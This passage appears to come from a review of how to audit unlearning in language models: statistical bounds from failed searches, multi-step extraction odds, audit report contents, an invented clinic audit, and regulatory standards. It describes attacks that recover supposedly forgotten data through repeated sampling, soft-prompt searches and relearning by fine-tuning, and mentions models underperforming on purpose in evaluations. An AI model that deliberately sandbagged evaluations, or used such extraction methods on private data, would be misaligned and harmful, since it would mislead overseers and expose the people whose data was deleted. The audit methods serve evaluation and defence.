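The method can't be fitted without hits, so an auditor whose search has found nothing has to use the bound for a clean record. It also assumes that tries are independent, which rules out searches that use earlier results to choose later tries. If the judge makes occasional mistakes, even a model without the capability will produce a rising curve, so the auditor should fit the reference model's curve as well. Feng and colleagues tested their predictions on safety training, and the accuracy of those predictions for unlearned models is unknown.

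Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a similar curve to unlearned models, starting from the result after one try. For LoUK, the curve gives 52% after 128 tries, but the measured value is 60%. Extended to 1,000 tries, it predicts 64%, only four points above the value measured at 128. This kind of fit can underestimate leakage when a method leaks little at first and more later.

### Tasks with several steps

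Some forgotten capabilities are useful only if someone recovers several parts, such as all the steps of a procedure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much one can infer about such a task from a clean record. The central question is whether an attacker whose attempt fails loses the steps that already worked. They wrote their method for AI agents, but this question also applies to unlearning.

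Suppose an attack has k steps, each of which succeeds with a small probability p per attempt, and the attacker makes B attempts in total. If the attacker has to start over after every failure, the chance of finishing is roughly B · pᵏ. If they keep every completed step, the chance is roughly (B · p)ᵏ / k!, which grows much faster with B.

In their example, a task has four steps, and an auditor tests each step ten times without a success. The auditor wants to claim with 97.5% confidence that the chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If the steps are equally hard, the 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% per step, which gives a chance of about 0.006% for four successes in a row. When a failure erases all progress, a run of four successes can end at any of the last B − 3 of B attempts, and the claim holds for up to 169 attempts. When progress is kept, the four successes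 need not be consecutive, and the claim holds for only up to ten attempts.

The difference grows with the size of the campaign. For 1,000 attempts at 95% confidence, the certificate requires 52 clean tests in total if failures erase progress and about 4,300 if they don't. Someone who questions a chatbot about a procedure can write down each correct step and move on to the next, so auditors of unlearning should normally assume that progress is kept.

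The calculation also assumes that no step becomes easier for the attacker than it was in the audit, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The audit doesn't test this, and the assumption fails if one hidden variable determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If that variable makes every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns and fail in the rest, the attacker finishes a two-step task in two attempts 1% of the time, but multiplying the two steps' 1% success rates gives 0.01%. Attempts on unlearned models may often be linked like this, because one optimized prompt can work on many questions, and a user who finds a prompt that works for the first step will try it on the second.

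### What the report should contain

These calculations mean little unless readers know what the auditor tested. A report should give at least:

- the exact claim, with the facts or skills, the model version and the number of attempts it covers
- the attacker's access, for example a chat window, token probabilities or the weights
- the reference model, how the developer made it and how it differs from full retraining
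- each search, with its settings, its starting points and the number of runs
- the controls against injected answers
- the sensitivity of the searches, measured on models that have the capability
- the results for each question format, with those of the original and reference models
- the cost of relearning, compared with the same two models
- each bound, with the inputs or the search procedure it applies to
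- what the auditor didn't test

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a bound in the model's documentation, along with the scoring rule and the distribution of prompts. Anyone who adopts the model could then recompute the bound with the same prompts or with ones that resemble their own use.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show why the auditor should try each test on a reference model first. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. Their test compares a model's loss on the 200 deleted records with its loss on records never used in fine-tuning. It gives an AUC, which is 0.5 if the two groups look alike and near 0 or 1 if they are easy to tell apart.

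The retrained models had been fine-tuned on neither the deleted records nor the comparison group, so their AUC should have been close to 0.5. It was 0.47 for both models when the records were scientific abstracts, but 0.12 and 0.26 when they were passages from books, so the test would have wrongly failed both models on the books. The cause seems to have been the comparison group, which came from a different pool of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced it with unused records from the same pool as the deleted ones, the second model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

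They therefore use a test to judge unlearning only if retrained models score between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. An unlearned model then has to pass three checks at once:

- Its own AUC must be in that range.
- Its loss on the deleted records must have moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, with little change on the retained records.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, must not have risen by more than 10% on other data.

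No tested version of the three unlearning methods met all three cutoffs on the valid test. The results apply to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the cutoffs themselves.

Checking one number at a time would have produced some false successes. Four of seven settings of a gradient-ascent method had an average AUC near 0.5, but they also raised perplexity on the retained records at least twelvefold. At another setting, the averages over three training runs met the limits for loss and perplexity, but only one of the three models met both. Gulati and Wunder judge each model separately and call a setting inconclusive if some runs pass and others fail.

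A report also needs to name the exact version of the model. When Gulati and Wunder gave their models a routine update with 200 new records and deleted nothing, the loss on the forget set still rose. The rise was 13% of what retraining would have caused for the abstracts and 6% for the books. An update can therefore look a little like forgetting, and the results of an earlier audit may no longer hold after it.

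### A fictional report

The clinic, the model and all the results below are invented. The clinic fine-tuned a chat model on the records of 5,000 patients, each of whom had a code of three random letters and three random digits. It then tried to remove this information from the model.

| Item | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A chat user who asks version 2.1 about one patient up to 100 times won't get that patient's code |
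| Access | Chat at the default sampling settings, without weights or token probabilities |
| Reference | Three models with the same fine-tuning, minus the 5,000 records |
| Searches | 100 questions about each of 300 random patients, with random wording from a fixed set of templates; one universal soft prompt from each of 59 random starts, as a stress test |
| Injection controls | Soft prompts trained on 100 other patients; no access to the 300 test codes; no hits on the reference models |
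| Sensitivity | Found codes in 19 of 20 models that had learned the records and then learned to refuse; at least 78% with 95% confidence |
| Results by format | No correct code from direct questions, forms to fill in or letters to complete; at least 88% of codes from the original model in each format |
| Relearning | Brief fine-tuning on 100 patients' codes brought back 61% of the 300 test codes, and none from the reference models |
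| Bounds | At most 1% of patients exposed to 100 template questions; at most 5% of soft-prompt starts successful (each with 95% confidence) |
| Not tested | Other languages, longer conversations, users who know part of a code |
| Verdict | Not recovered within the stated budget |

The first bound treats each patient as one trial, so it holds even if the 100 replies about a patient aren't independent. It still allows for 50 exposed patients among the 5,000. The clinic could reduce that uncertainty by testing all 5,000 patients, which would take 500,000 replies.

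One correct code from the chat searches would have changed the verdict to "recovered". There are 17.6 million possible codes, so the chance of at least one match by luck in 30,000 replies is about 0.2%. The verdict would have been "uncertified" if the searches had detected only six of the 20 control models, or if the reference models had also produced correct codes. Either result would have left the auditor without a sound basis for a pass or a fail.

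The verdict applies only to chat access. The fine-tuning result shows that many codes are still in the weights, so a claim that they were gone from there would get the verdict "recovered". On this evidence, the clinic shouldn't publish the model.

A developer who gets a bad result can add protection around the model. For example, Goel and colleagues propose using their measure of leftover information to decide when a deployed model should decline a sensitive question. Such a filter would lower the risk for a chat service, but not for a downloadable model.

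### What to call the result

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims that meet their retraining-based definition. They use other names for most methods in this field, classifying gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, Who's Harry Potter as editing, and teaching a model to say "I don't know" as refusal.

Yoon and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that a company may only need its model to stop giving out certain information. They agree that this can be enough, but they regard it as a different goal with its own tests. The second is that retraining is too expensive. They reply that researchers can name and justify a substitute or describe the goal in other words. The third is that the retrained model may be the wrong target, since it can invent answers. They accept that it can invent answers, because their definition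 concerns the influence of particular data and does not guarantee what the model will say.

As a compromise, they also discuss keeping "unlearning" as a general term and adding qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". They find this reasonable if each qualifier comes with a stated reference and a matching test. It seems the most practical solution, since the broad usage is unlikely to disappear. The stricter term wouldn't guarantee better evidence either. Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers use TOFU but leave out its retrained model. The choice of standard matters more than the choice of word. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' results, for example, RULE is the best model when the standard is non-disclosure, but it is far from the retrained model when the standard is equivalence.

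A related proposal would give people evidence that a company has acted on their deletion request. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call this auditability. The company compares the original model's probabilities for a text, p₀, with the unlearned model's, p_u:

G = average over the text's tokens of (log p₀ − log p_u)

If G is high for the deleted data and near zero for the rest, the company can show that the change affected the right records. If an unlearning method leaves too little difference, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further, aiming for a G of at least 6 on the deleted data. A G of 6 means that the average deleted token has become about 400 times less likely.

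Outsiders could notice such a large change and work out what someone had asked to delete. To hide the change, the system uses the original model to write replies and the unlearned model to check them. If a draft has a high G, the system rejects it and blocks its words from the next attempt. On TOFU, with a Llama 8B model and 20 forgotten authors, the average AUC for telling deleted from retained data rose from 0.94 to 0.997 across eleven unlearning methods. The replies also became harder for an outsider to tell apart. On a set of news articles, however, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the system also blocked many legitimate answers.

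This is useful evidence that the company did something to the right records, but weak evidence that it deleted them. The system still runs the original model, with all the supposedly deleted data in its weights. The company also trains for the statistic it later presents as proof, and the user has to trust its calculation. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could extract the data.

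A high AUC may not establish whether a particular record was deleted either. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, detectors that compared the models before and after retraining had an AUC above 0.99. But Gulati and Wunder estimate that if one record in 101 had been deleted, only 37% to 79% of the records flagged as deleted would be correctly flagged.

### What authorities ask for

European data protection law gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, but as Gulati and Wunder point out, it doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, came closer to defining such a test in a December 2024 opinion on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must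 the likelihood that the model would reveal it in reply to queries, whether or not the user intended this. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Under the opinion, they can also ask for evidence such as documented tests against known attacks.

This standard sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A bound on the risk from a single attempt would be hard to defend, since an attacker who can query the model once can usually query it a thousand times. A low average risk across many people would also be hard to defend if one person's data came out every time.

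Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate the dangerous capabilities of models that pose systemic risks. The elicitation must match what realistic misusers could do, and developers must also guard against models that underperform on purpose. A low score on plain multiple-choice questions after unlearning would hardly meet that standard. For a model with public weights, realistic misuse includes fine-tuning, so the evaluation should too.

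### A developer's claim

The claim in *Who's Harry Potter* can be compared with the list above. Eldan and Russinovich, who worked at Microsoft, reported in 2023 that they had effectively erased their model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. They published the weights so that others could test this, which many developers don't do.

The claim covered recall in general, but the main evidence was the Familiarity score. The evaluation had no reference model trained without the books, no measured sensitivity and no limit on the number of attempts, even though anyone could download the weights and keep trying. The verdict for this model would be "recovered", since repeated sampling alone later recovered many of the answers. A narrower claim, that the model rarely answers questions about the books correctly when asked once, would have remained valid.
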